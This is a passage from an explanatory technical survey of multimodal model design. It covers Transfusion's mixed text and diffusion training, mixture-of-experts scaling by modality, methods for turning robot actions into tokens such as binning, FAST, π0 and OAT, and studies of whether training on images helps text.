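Suppose an image consists of two numbers, (2, 1), and the noise is (0, −1). A quarter of the way from the noise to the image, the mixture is (0.5, −0.5), and the correct direction is (2, 2). Following that direction for the remaining three quarters adds (1.5, 1.5), which gives (2, 1). If the network predicts (1.5, 2.5), the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

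The network starts generating an image with only noise and a prompt, and many different images would fit these. Its first prediction points towards a blurry average of them. The network therefore takes only a small step in that direction, then predicts again from the new position, and each step rules out more of the possibilities. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps. Each step updates all the image's tokens at once, so an image takes 25 passes through the network, compared with 1,024 in Chameleon. After the last step, the network adds a marker that closes the image and goes back to writing text.

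### The attention mask

The two losses need different attention masks. Text needs the causal mask, or the network could copy the next word. Patches of an image have no natural order, and a patch in the top left corner may depend on one at the bottom right. In Transfusion, token $i$ can therefore draw on token $j$ if

$$j \le i \quad \text{or} \quad i \text{ and } j \text{ belong to the same image}$$

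In a sequence made up of the word "dog", three patches and the word "runs", each patch draws on "dog" and all three patches, but not on "runs". "Runs" draws on everything before it. Letting patches draw on later patches doesn't reveal what the network has to predict, because every patch contains noise and the network isn't predicting the next patch.

The mask strongly affects image quality when a plain matrix converts the latents into tokens. Zhou and colleagues measured quality with FID, a statistical distance from real photographs where lower is better. With the matrix, two-way attention within an image improved FID from 61.3 to 20.3. When they replaced the matrix with small convolutional networks at the input and output, two-way attention improved FID only from 16.8 to 16.7, because these networks already pass information between neighbouring patches in both directions.

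In a 7-billion-parameter model with two-way attention, the convolutional layers also improved FID from 18.6 to 16.0 and gave better captions, while adding only 3.8% to the parameters. As with hybrid vision networks, some built-in knowledge of images helped, and it still did at the largest size tested.

As a side effect of mixing the losses, the model has to learn a caption that follows an image from a noisy version of that image. Limiting the noise in those cases raised a caption score from 25.4 to 29.4 in the 0.76-billion-parameter model and hardly affected anything else.

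### Continuous against discrete

Zhou and colleagues also trained their own versions of Chameleon with the same data and computation as Transfusion. The image autoencoders were identical except for the codebook. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models. Its last column is the share of Chameleon's computation that Transfusion needs to reach the same score, estimated from trends across model sizes.

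| Test | Transfusion | Chameleon | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 49% |
| Image captions, CIDEr (higher is better) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Generated images, FID (lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 3% |

The advantage in text is unexpected, since both models learn text the same way. Chameleon's stability measures explain part of it. For the rest, Zhou and colleagues suggest that words and image codes compete for probability in the same output list, or that diffusion needs fewer parameters for images, so more are left for text. They did not test either explanation.

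Transfusion also uses fewer tokens per image, so it processes more images for the same number of tokens. This probably isn't the main reason for its lead, because a smaller Transfusion model had an FID of 21.0 with 1,024 tokens per image, close to its 20.3 with 256.

After a longer training run on 2 trillion tokens, Transfusion matched the average score of the first Llama on text tests. It scored 0.63 on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects and colours in the prompt. Among models that use discrete image tokens, Meta's original Chameleon scored 0.39, and Emu3 scored 0.66 with prompts expanded by a language model. So discrete tokens can also produce good pictures with enough training and a better tokenizer. The controlled comparison favours continuous tokens mainly on efficiency, and it tests only one way of making discrete ones.

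### One encoder or two?

Tong and colleagues trained a series of Transfusion-style models from scratch to find out how much modalities should share besides the Transformer, starting with the image encoder. Researchers had usually assumed that a model needs semantic features to understand images and autoencoder latents to generate them, so some models have both kinds of encoder.

Tong and colleagues used a single semantic encoder, SigLIP 2, for both understanding and generating images. They paired it with a decoder from earlier work that turns its features back into pixels, and they call the combination a representation autoencoder. It beat the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 at answering questions about images and following prompts. It also beat a two-encoder model that used SigLIP 2 for understanding and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder for generation. Raw pixels gave the best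 text perplexity by a small margin and came fairly close on questions about images, but produced worse pictures.

Semantic features omit fine detail, which seems to conflict with this result. From the first layer of SigLIP 2 to the last, the accuracy of a simple classifier rises from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the quality of rebuilt images falls from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels. But the tests in this comparison mostly measure whether the right things are in the picture. A test of small lettering might favour the autoencoders, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that semantic encoders can still be worse at reproducing detail.

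Only the Transformer was trained from scratch here. SigLIP 2 had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images, which gives it an advantage over raw pixels. But captions can't fully explain the results, because encoders trained on images alone also beat the autoencoders.

### Separate feed-forward layers

Each Transformer layer can use the same attention for all tokens but separate feed-forward networks for text and image tokens. Tong and colleagues tested this change first, then added others one at a time. The image score measures how well pictures match long, detailed prompts.

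| Design | Text perplexity | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shared, autoencoder latents | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| The same, with SigLIP 2 features | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Separate feed-forward layers add no computation, since each token still passes through only one. They do take more memory, because the default model has to store 2.3 billion parameters, though each token uses only 1.5 billion. Part of the gain may come from these extra parameters, regardless of the modalities involved.

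### Mixture of experts

Giving text and images one feed-forward network each divides the capacity equally, which may not be the best split. A mixture of experts lets training decide. It replaces the feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

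Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for token $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. In Tong and colleagues' standard setting, a layer has 256 experts and each token uses 16. Each expert's inner layer is 512 numbers wide, so the 16 together take as much computation as one feed-forward network with a width of 8,192. The whole model has 13.5 billion parameters, but each token uses only 1.5 billion. An extra loss pushes the router to spread tokens across the experts.

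Many small experts worked better than a few large ones. With the computation per token held constant, reducing the inner width of each expert from 8,192 improved results for images down to a width of about 2,048, and for text down to 512. Increasing the total number of experts from 32 to 1,008 also helped both.

Tong and colleagues see this as evidence that competition between modalities comes largely from rigid design. But most of the drop in text perplexity probably comes from the extra capacity of a mixture of experts rather than from separating the modalities. With $10^{21}$ operations of training, their switch to a mixture of experts lowered perplexity from 13.6 to 12.0 in a text-only model and from 13.3 to 12.3 in a multimodal one. The text-only model improved more, even though it had no second modality to compete with.

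Learned routing still has an advantage over fixed rules. Shukor and colleagues found that a learned router did better on captions and mixed documents than one that sent all image tokens to one expert and all text tokens to another. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, a mixture of experts beat a design that also separates the attention weights by modality.

### Which experts specialise

Experts specialize by modality without being instructed to. Tong and colleagues counted which tokens each expert received in a model trained on a trillion tokens. Most experts handled mainly text, despite the loss that encourages an even spread. The early layers had mostly text experts, while the later layers had more image experts and more that handled both. The researchers interpret this as the model processing the modalities separately at first and combining them later.

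Shukor and colleagues found a different pattern in a smaller model with eight experts per layer. Specialisation was strongest in the first layers, weakened in the middle, and rose again towards the end. The difference may come from the inputs, though neither team tested this. Shukor and colleagues' network received raw patches, so its early layers had to carry out the first stages of visual processing, which SigLIP 2 had already done for Tong and colleagues' network.

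Understanding and generating images used the same experts. In every layer that Tong and colleagues examined, the rates at which the router chose each expert for the two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.90. The image experts didn't specialise in particular noise levels. This is the best evidence here that reading and writing images can share the same parts of a network, although it shows only that both tasks activate the same experts, not that the experts do the same computation for both.

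### Images need more data as models grow

Tong and colleagues then repeated the Chinchilla analysis for each modality within one model. For each compute budget $C$, they found the numbers of parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ that gave the lowest loss, and fitted $N \propto C^a$ and $D \propto C^b$.

| Model | Loss | Parameters, $a$ | Data, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Dense | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
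| Mixture of experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Mixture of experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters. For text, the results for dense models are close to Chinchilla's, with parameters and data growing at nearly the same rate. For images, most extra computation should go into more data.

A single model has only one size, so the practical question is how much data each modality needs at that size. If $N \propto C^a$, then $C \propto N^{1/a}$, and substituting this into $D \propto C^b$ gives

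$$D \propto N^{b/a}$$

For text, $b/a$ = 0.53/0.47 = 1.13, and for images it is 0.63/0.37 = 1.70. Growing from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies $N$ by 100. The best amount of text then grows by $100^{1.13}$, or about 180 times, and the best amount of image data by $100^{1.70}$, or about 2,500 times. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{D_{\text{images}}}{D_{\text{text}}} \propto N^{1.70-1.13} = N^{0.57}, \qquad 100^{0.57} \approx 14$$

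At 1 trillion parameters, the ratio would be about 51 times what it was at 1 billion. A developer would have to either train on too few images or do far more training than the text requires.

The 14-fold figure compares the modalities at the same model size but very different compute budgets. At the same budget, the ratio grows only as $C^{0.10}$, so a thousandfold increase in computation doubles it. The forecast also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Tong and colleagues compare their models at $10^{21}$ operations, while the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies about $10^{24}$ for a model with 100 billion parameters. Small errors in the exponents would change the result considerably.

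A mixture of experts narrows the gap, mostly by changing the text exponents. A model benefits from having many parameters to store what it learns from text, and the experts supply them without adding computation per token. More of the budget can then go into the additional data that images require. With the exponents in the table, the ratio grows as $N^{0.34}$, where $N$ now counts only the parameters that each token uses. A hundredfold increase in $N$ multiplies the ratio by about 5 instead of 14.

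Other studies found different exponents. Shukor and colleagues report 0.36 for parameters and 0.66 for data for their early-fusion mixture of experts, close to the image row of the table. Wu and colleagues, who also used a mixture of experts without an image encoder, found nearly the reverse for text, about 0.65 and 0.35. The models in both studies produced only text, and the studies defined model size and budget differently. The claim that images need relatively more data therefore rests mainly on one set of experiments with one image encoder.

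### Adding speech

Models that also speak often combine these methods. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, from September 2025, has two main parts, the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker is a mixture-of-experts language model that takes text, images, video and sound through separate encoders and writes text, much as LLaVA does. The Talker is a smaller Transformer that generates speech codec tokens at 12.5 frames a second, the same rate as Mimi. A light convolutional network turns the tokens into sound. Speech can start before the Thinker has finished its answer. Qwen3-Omni is one network only in a loose sense, because its two Transformers have separate weights. It also cannot generate images.

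In *NEXT-OMNI*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to build a model that can turn any modality into any other with a single method, discrete flow matching. This method applies the idea of flow matching to tokens from a fixed list.

### What the frontier laboratories disclose

The companies with the strongest models publish much less about their designs. OpenAI withheld the architecture, model size and training method from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In 2024 the company described GPT-4o as a single network trained end to end on text, images and audio, but did not explain how the model makes its tokens or which losses it was trained with.

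Google has given somewhat more detail. According to its 2023 report, the first Gemini models were trained jointly on several modalities from the beginning, output images as discrete tokens, and received sound as features from a separate speech model. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 added that the models are mixture-of-experts Transformers. Neither report gave parameter counts for the large models or the proportions of text, images and sound in the training data. Anthropic publishes long safety evaluations of its Claude models but has not described how they process images.

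These statements support the view that leading models process several modalities in one Transformer. They don't show whether the companies prefer discrete or continuous tokens today, or how many weights the modalities share. Almost all the controlled evidence on those questions comes from models with fewer than 10 billion active parameters.

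## How are robot movements turned into tokens?

A robot action is a short list of numbers that specifies the robot's next small movement. For an arm with a gripper, the list usually has seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for the gripper. Some systems use joint angles instead. A robot with two arms needs 14 numbers. The control software issues a new list between five and fifty times a second, depending on the robot and the task. Most current systems predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. This keeps the movement consistent and gives small errors fewer chances to build up.

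An action chunk resembles a very short recording with 7 or 14 channels, and developers can handle it in similar ways to speech. They can turn it into discrete tokens for next-token prediction, or generate the continuous numbers by flow matching. For robot control, the network also has to produce the next movement before the robot needs it.

### Binning

The simplest method, binning, cuts the range of each number into equal intervals and uses the index of the interval as the token. With $B$ bins on a range from −1 to 1, a value $a$ becomes

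$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{a+1}{2}\,B \right\rfloor$$

For $a = 0.3$ and 256 bins, this gives 0.65 × 256 = 166.4, so the token is 166. That bin runs from 0.297 to 0.305, and the decoder returns its midpoint, 0.301. The error is never more than 0.004.

More bins make this error smaller, but they don't always improve the robot's performance. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) compared 16, 32 and 64 bins and reports the highest success rate with 32. However, the model had already been trained with 256 bins, so it also had to relearn what the tokens stood for in each setting.

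Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, used binning to put control tasks in the same sequence as text. Their model, DeepMind's Gato, first uses a logarithmic formula to bring larger values into the range from −1 to 1, then sorts continuous values into 1,024 bins. Its 32,000 text tokens are numbered from 0 and the bins from 32,000, so a joint value of 0.3 becomes token 32,665. Gato also takes in images, as patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but doesn't predict them because the loss covers only text and actions. To control a robot, Gato generates the numbers of an action one at a time. The robot carries out the action, and the software adds the new camera images and sensor readings to the sequence.

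Reed and colleagues limited Gato to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real arm in real time. About 85% of its training sequences came from control tasks, mostly recordings of specialised agents in games and simulators. With a single set of weights, it reached more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of 604 tasks. It played 23 Atari games at least as well as an average person, but a network of the same design trained only on Atari did so in 44. On a real arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as an earlier network trained for that one task. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of a new stacking order, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. These results are evidence that one network can learn hundreds of control tasks, though Gato rarely did them better than a specialist.

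Later in 2022, *RT-1*, by Brohan, Brown and colleagues, introduced a Transformer that Google built specifically for real robots. It has only 35 million parameters, according to *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which retrained it on data from many robots. In the retrained version, an action consists of eight numbers, each placed in one of 256 bins. Seven describe the movement of the hand and gripper, and one ends the task.

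*RT-2* (2023) kept the bins but wrote their numbers in the vocabulary of a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. An action becomes a string of bin numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". The model learns to respond to a camera image and an instruction with such a string, just as it would answer a question in words. The network does not have to change, so developers can start from any trained vision-language model and hope that some of its knowledge carries over to the robot. Such models are called vision-language-action models. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, replaced the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary with action tokens, as *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes.

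### Why binning fails at high control rates

Controlling a two-armed robot as it folds a shirt takes 14 numbers 50 times a second. If each number becomes one token, one second of movement is 700 tokens. The network has to generate them one after another, which is slow. Training also works less well because consecutive actions are almost the same.

Suppose a joint moves through half its range in one second. At five actions a second, its value shifts by about 26 bins from one action to the next, compared with fewer than three at 50 actions a second. At that higher rate, a joint moving a tenth as fast changes bins only about once every four actions, so a network that always repeats the joint's last token is right about three quarters of the time without having learned anything about the task.

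Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a toy problem in *FAST*. They trained a small Transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points, and varied only the sampling rate, from 25 to 800 steps per curve. The curves were equally complex at every rate. With 256 bins, predictions were accurate at low rates, but the error rose steeply as the rate increased, until the network just repeated the first value. On real robots, models trained with binning made no progress at clearing a table at 20 actions a second or folding T-shirts at 50.

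### FAST

FAST is a tokenizer that compresses an action chunk in much the same way as JPEG compresses a photograph. It first rescales each dimension so that all but the most extreme 2% of values lie between −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a series of $H$ values $a_0, \ldots, a_{H-1}$ as a sum of waves. With the usual scaling, the amount of wave $j$ is

$$C_j = s_j \sum_{n=0}^{H-1} a_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi j (2n+1)}{2H}\right)$$

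where $s_0 = \sqrt{1/H}$ and every other $s_j$ is $\sqrt{2/H}$. The first coefficient reflects the average value, the next ones the overall shape, and the last ones sudden jumps.

If a joint moves steadily through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its coefficients are 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. FAST multiplies them by 10 and rounds the results to 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing these steps returns 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so two numbers describe the movement fairly well. In a smooth chunk of 50 actions, most of the coefficients round to zero.

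FAST then puts the integers in a single sequence, starting with the lowest frequency of every joint. This way the network predicts the rough shape of the whole movement before the details, which Pertsch and colleagues found made the robot's behaviour more stable. Finally, FAST applies byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to build word fragments. It repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair of symbols into a new symbol, so a long run of zeros shrinks to one or two tokens. This step loses no information, and its list of 1,024 tokens is the only part of FAST learned from data.

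The table compares the number of tokens for one second of movement, at similar accuracy.

| Dataset | Numbers per action | Actions per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST uses roughly 30 tokens per arm per second in most of these cases, whatever the control rate. For shirt folding, it reduces 5,600 bits to about 530. Models trained with FAST learned both tasks on which binning had failed. Without byte-pair encoding, the models did worse, but still better than with binning. Pertsch and colleagues also trained a general version, FAST+, on a million chunks from many different robot bodies. It did about as well as tokenizers fitted to each dataset.

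Generating the tokens one at a time is still slow. A model with FAST took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement on a desktop graphics card, while a rival design took 100 milliseconds.

### A separate module for movement

That rival was π0, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) started with PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and added an "action expert", a smaller set of Transformer weights with 300 million parameters. PaliGemma's weights process the images and words, while the expert's process the robot's joint positions and future actions. The two sets interact in the attention layers, where action tokens can draw on information from all the image and instruction tokens.

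Each action in the chunk is one continuous token, so a chunk of 50 actions takes 50 tokens, even if each action contains 14 numbers. The expert generates the movement by flow matching in ten steps, updating all 50 actions at each step. The large model runs only once per chunk, because the software stores its keys and values and reuses them at each step. This lets π0 control a robot at up to 50 actions a second, although it produces a new chunk at most about ten times a second.

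Flow matching also handles cases where several movements would be right. If half of the demonstrations reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict the average would steer into the cup. Flow matching starts from random noise and can produce a movement around either side.

The design builds on Transfusion, but Black and colleagues report that giving actions their own weights worked better than sharing all of them.

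### Protecting the language model

The action expert begins training with random weights, so its early errors carry little information about how the vision-language model should change. The gradients still pass through the attention layers and adjust that model's weights. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that this slows training and makes the robot worse at following instructions. In one of their examples, a person asks π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and the robot picks up a piece of rubbish instead.

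Freezing the vision-language model would protect its knowledge, but robots trained that way scored 0%. The model had never trained on robot data, so its features did not contain enough of what the expert needed.

The researchers, also at Physical Intelligence, therefore trained the vision-language model and the expert at the same time but on different targets. The vision-language model learns to predict the movement as FAST tokens, along with ordinary text about images, and the expert learns to produce the same movement by flow matching. The attention for action tokens becomes

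$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_a\,[\text{sg}(K_b),\, K_a]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)[\text{sg}(V_b),\, V_a]$$

where $a$ marks the expert's queries, keys and values and $b$ marks those of the vision-language model. As in image codebooks, sg blocks gradients, so the expert can use the large model's features but can't change them. A mask also keeps the FAST tokens and the continuous actions from drawing on each other, since either would give away the answer to the other. When the robot is running, the system skips the FAST tokens and uses only the expert.

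On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new method to do about as well. The model that generated FAST tokens directly learned as quickly as the new method and followed instructions well, but took twice as long to clear the table. The extra loss adds about 20% to the computation of each training step, but training still takes less computation overall because the model learns faster.

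The new method's advantage is less clear in other tests. On a standard one-armed robot, it scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and the FAST model 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09, so the ranges overlap. On the long tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the new method succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts whole chunks in parallel. Driess and colleagues also found that a version without the gradient block could follow instructions well if they mixed enough image and text data into the training. A version with no separate expert, which ran flow matching through the vision-language model's own weights, followed instructions better than π0. This supports their explanation, because that version started with far fewer random weights.

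This research gave discrete action tokens a second use, as a training target that teaches the large model about movement but does not control the robot. *NAT* (2026) notes that several later models with continuous action experts use them this way.

### What makes a good action token?

*OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for action tokens. The sequence should be short, every possible sequence should decode into a valid movement, and the most important information should come first. Binning meets only the second requirement. FAST produces short sequences with the most important information first, but a network can generate FAST tokens that don't decode. Each token stands for a varying number of coefficients, so a generated sequence might unpack into 690 coefficients when the movement needs exactly 700. Earlier learned tokenizers, which work much like the VQ-VAE,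 produce short sequences that always decode, but their tokens are in no useful order.

OAT, short for ordered action tokenization, is a learned tokenizer designed to meet all three. A Transformer encodes a chunk as eight vectors, and finite scalar quantisation rounds each one to a token. During training, a random number of tokens at the end of the sequence are hidden, and the decoder still has to rebuild the whole movement. The first token is never hidden, so it comes to hold the rough course of the movement, and later tokens add detail. In one example, the error fell from 0.592 with one token to 0.446 with two, 0.038 with four and 0.009 with all eight. A robot can therefore stop generating tokens early and still get a usable movement.

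Across more than 20 tasks, OAT outperformed binning, FAST, an earlier learned tokenizer and a diffusion-based policy. A longer version, *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), speeds up generation by predicting tokens in groups that double in size, so eight tokens take four passes instead of eight.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec*, emphasise a different property, which is how many tokens neighbouring chunks share. Two chunks that start a moment apart contain nearly the same movement, but a tokenizer may give them very different tokens, and the network then has to learn different answers for almost identical images. Dong and colleagues built tokenizers in which neighbouring chunks shared 26%, 40% or 70% of their tokens, and more overlap led to faster learning. After only 500 training steps, a small model using the tokenizer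 with 70% overlap succeeded on 33.4% of one set of LIBERO tasks, compared with 8.2% for an ordinary learned tokenizer and 2% for FAST.

They then trained the same 2.2-billion-parameter vision-language model on LIBERO with different tokenizers and no earlier robot training.

| Tokenizer | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Actions written out as raw numbers | 49.6% |
| Binning | 53.4% |
| FAST | 90.6% |
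| ActionCodec | 95.5% |
| ActionCodec, predicting tokens in blocks | 97.4% |

Dong and colleagues used the same network for each format, but the low score for binning may partly reflect how they trained the model. They also list a score of 94.7% for VLA-0, a model that writes binned actions as ordinary numbers and also had no earlier robot training. With the right training, a simple format can evidently score nearly as well as a sophisticated one on these tasks.

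In the basic version of OAT, each token builds on the ones before it. ActionCodec computes each token without reference to the others, and Dong and colleagues found that one wrong token then does less damage to the rest of the movement. Neither study settles which approach is better, since a clear order helps the network predict the next token but also lets an early mistake spread.

In *X-Tokenizer*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to give the tokens more meaning. They use residual quantisation, as in audio codecs, and train the first codebook to capture the purpose of a movement, such as reaching for a cup. The remaining codebooks add precision. They also train the encoder to match its output to the features that a vision-language model computes from the camera images. X-Tokenizer supplies only training targets, and a flow-matching module moves the robot. Replacing FAST with X-Tokenizer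 in this role raised the score on long tasks from 61.0 to 69.25, and a score for understanding images and text from 75.7 to 85.9.

### Actions in plain language

A vision-language model already has word tokens that can describe movement. *Actions as Language*, presented at a 2026 conference, argues that models forget what they learned earlier because robot data look so unlike the text and images they first trained on. It proposes describing the actions in language.

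*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to large collections of robot data. Software adds up the small movements in a chunk and uses the total to fill in a template with a verb, a direction, an amount and a unit. If the hand ends up 2.8 centimetres further forward and 5.1 centimetres lower, the target text is "move forward 3 cm, move down 5 cm". Rotations become phrases such as "tilt forward 30 degrees". The conversion needs no trained tokenizer or human labels. Directions are relative to the robot's base in half of the examples and to its hand in the other half, and the prompt specifies which.

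These phrases leave out the path between the start and end of the chunk and round distances to whole centimetres, so they are too coarse for delicate work. They are also slow to generate. Zha and colleagues list earlier models that write out actions as text at 0.2 to 4 updates a second. LAP's 3-billion-parameter model therefore uses the phrases only in training. A flow-matching expert, trained with blocked gradients, handles control, and the model runs at 25 updates a second. It succeeded more than half the time on robot arms that were not in its training data, about twice as often as the best earlier models.

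### One more token stream, or a separate module?

The strongest case for treating actions as one more token stream is *RoboOmni*, a 2026 model that generates movements as tokens alongside words and images. It has no motor module, and it predicts a short run of movements at once instead of one token at a time. Its developers report record success rates on standard tests and say it runs about 27 times as fast as earlier unified models. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) instead converts continuous actions into the image-patch format that its main network already uses. According to the same paper, however, most recent vision-language-action models generate movements with an additional module.

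The separate module is becoming more closely tied to the main network. In *UniWAM* (2026), language, video and actions each have their own weights but share attention in every layer. In *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model processes the half-finished movement at every flow-matching step, in a compact form produced by OAT's encoder. On four real-world tasks for two-armed robots, this method's average success rate was 20.8 percentage points higher than that of π0.5, a successor to π0.

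Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either design. When Dong and colleagues used ActionCodec's tokens only for training and added a separate module for control, the model succeeded on 94.3% of LIBERO tasks, slightly less than the 95.5% it achieved by generating the tokens directly. Speed is a better reason to use a separate module, because a real robot has to pause or act on old information while the network runs, whereas a simulator can wait. This is why actions are now another token stream in training, but most systems still use separate weights and flow matching to move the robot. If the faster decoding in RoboOmni and OAT also works on real robots at 50 actions a second, the separate module will lose its main practical advantage.

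## Do text, images and speech help one another in training?

Cross-modal transfer is an improvement in one modality that comes from training on another, and its size depends on the direction. Training on images barely changes a model's general language ability, but it seems to improve spatial reasoning by a few percentage points, even on text-only questions. In most experiments, training on text makes models better at generating images and answering questions about them. Training on text also helps speech models a great deal, but training on audio has almost no effect on how well a model learns text.

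### Extra data or real transfer?

In a July 2026 scaling study, Wu and colleagues compared models trained on text alone with models trained on the same text plus images. They used six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Every model trained on 250 billion text tokens, and some also trained on up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. The models trained with images did better on mazes and maps described entirely in words, and their lead over the text-only models grew with model size.

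But the images came with captions and with the text of illustrated documents, which often describes where things are. Including them also increased the training computation by as much as 30%. Better maze scores could come from the images, the accompanying text, or the longer training.

Holding total computation fixed rules out longer training as an explanation, but it also means that every image token replaces a text token. If the mixed model does worse on text, the images may have interfered with learning, or the model may just have trained on less text.

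In 2023, *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* proposed definitions for this problem. Two modalities are in competition if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models, each trained on the same number of tokens of its own modality. They are in synergy if the joint model does better. The paper fits the joint model's loss with

$$L(N,D_i,D_j) = \frac{L(N,D_i)+L(N,D_j)}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

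where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the numbers of tokens. The first term is the average loss of the two separate models. $C_{ij}$ is the most that the modalities can help each other, and the last two terms are the penalty for sharing one network, which shrinks as the network and the data grow. Suppose the separate models average 2.70 and $C_{ij}$ is 0.10. With a penalty of 0.15, the joint model's loss is 2.75, so the modalities compete. If a larger network reduces the penalty to 0.06, the joint model ends up 0.04 below the average of the separate ones.

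According to the fitted curves, the least compute at which a model trained on both speech and text would match separate models corresponds to about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate models. They tested only this pair at that scale, and because the formula averages the two losses, it can't show whether both modalities improved or one improved at the other's expense.

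Smaller joint models also tended to learn the modalities in turns. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, perplexity on speech stayed flat for roughly 15,000 steps while the average over both modalities kept improving. Larger models had fewer of these pauses, as one would expect if the modalities were competing for limited capacity.

### Images against blank padding

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of images by keeping the illustrated documents and blanking out only the images in them. This October study is by the same team as the July one and uses the same six model sizes. At each size, the researchers trained two models on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion multimodal tokens. One model received the image patches, while the other received the same empty padding vector in place of every patch. The text, data order, sequence lengths and training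 settings were identical, and both models learned to predict only text.

The researchers measured the effect of the pictures as the relative increase in loss when they are blank:

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{blank}} - L_{\text{image}}}{L_{\text{image}}}$$

For ordinary text without pictures, this gap ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%, so the pictures made practically no difference. For text that accompanies pictures, the gap grew from about 3.4% to 8.1% as the computation used for multimodal data increased 24-fold. A photograph of a red bus makes the words "red bus" easier to predict, and larger models with more training use such clues better. This benefit comes from having the picture available, so it isn't evidence that a model learns anything from pictures that it can use without them.

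Text-only tests are better evidence. On 15 general language tests, the paired models' averages differed by less than a percentage point at every size. At the largest size, the model with images scored 46.3% and the model with padding scored 45.8%.

The researchers then used 15 tests of spatial reasoning, again only in words, sorted into six groups. The largest model averaged 44.25% when trained with images and 39.87% when trained with padding. The table breaks these scores down by group. Its last column shows the average lead of the model trained with images across checkpoints taken throughout training.

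| Task group | With images | With padding | Average lead during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planning | 27.6% | 21.0% | 5.2 points |
| Navigation | 44.6% | 42.0% | 3.0 points |
| Locating objects | 40.0% | 33.5% | 2.9 points |
| Spatial relations | 44.0% | 41.2% | within 0.6 of zero |
| Geometry | 48.1% | 44.0% | within 0.6 of zero |
| Physical common sense | 61.2% | 57.5% | within 0.6 of zero |

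Images had an advantage in all six groups of tasks at the end, but the advantage was consistent only in the first three. Wu and colleagues point out that tasks in those three groups require keeping track of an arrangement or updating it step by step, such as following a route. The other three groups depend more on rules or facts that a model could learn from text.

The final scores make the benefit look larger than it was for most of training. At the largest model size, the overall lead averaged 1.9 points over the 13 checkpoints, and the model with padding was very slightly ahead at three of them. The lead also did not grow steadily with model size. It was 0.3 points at 71 million parameters, 3.6 at 128 million, zero at 340 million, about 1.2 at the next two sizes and 4.4 at 3 billion.

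Scores on individual tests are also noisy. The largest model with padding scored 4.2 points higher than its partner on one general reasoning test and 4.3 points lower on a test of social common sense. Averaging over 15 spatial tests should reduce much of this noise. But each score comes from a single training run, and the researchers caution that they have not established whether the results would repeat with different random seeds.

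In Blocksworld, the planning task, the model has to write out the moves that build a tower from separate blocks, and one illegal move or missing block counts as failure. For towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the largest model succeeded 16.6% of the time when trained with images and 13.0% with padding. The model trained with padding often wrote legal moves but stopped before finishing the tower. The model trained with images stopped early about half as often but made about twice as many illegal moves, such as trying to pick up a block that had another on top. Training with images may have taught the model to keep track of the whole arrangement, or may only have made it less likely to stop early.

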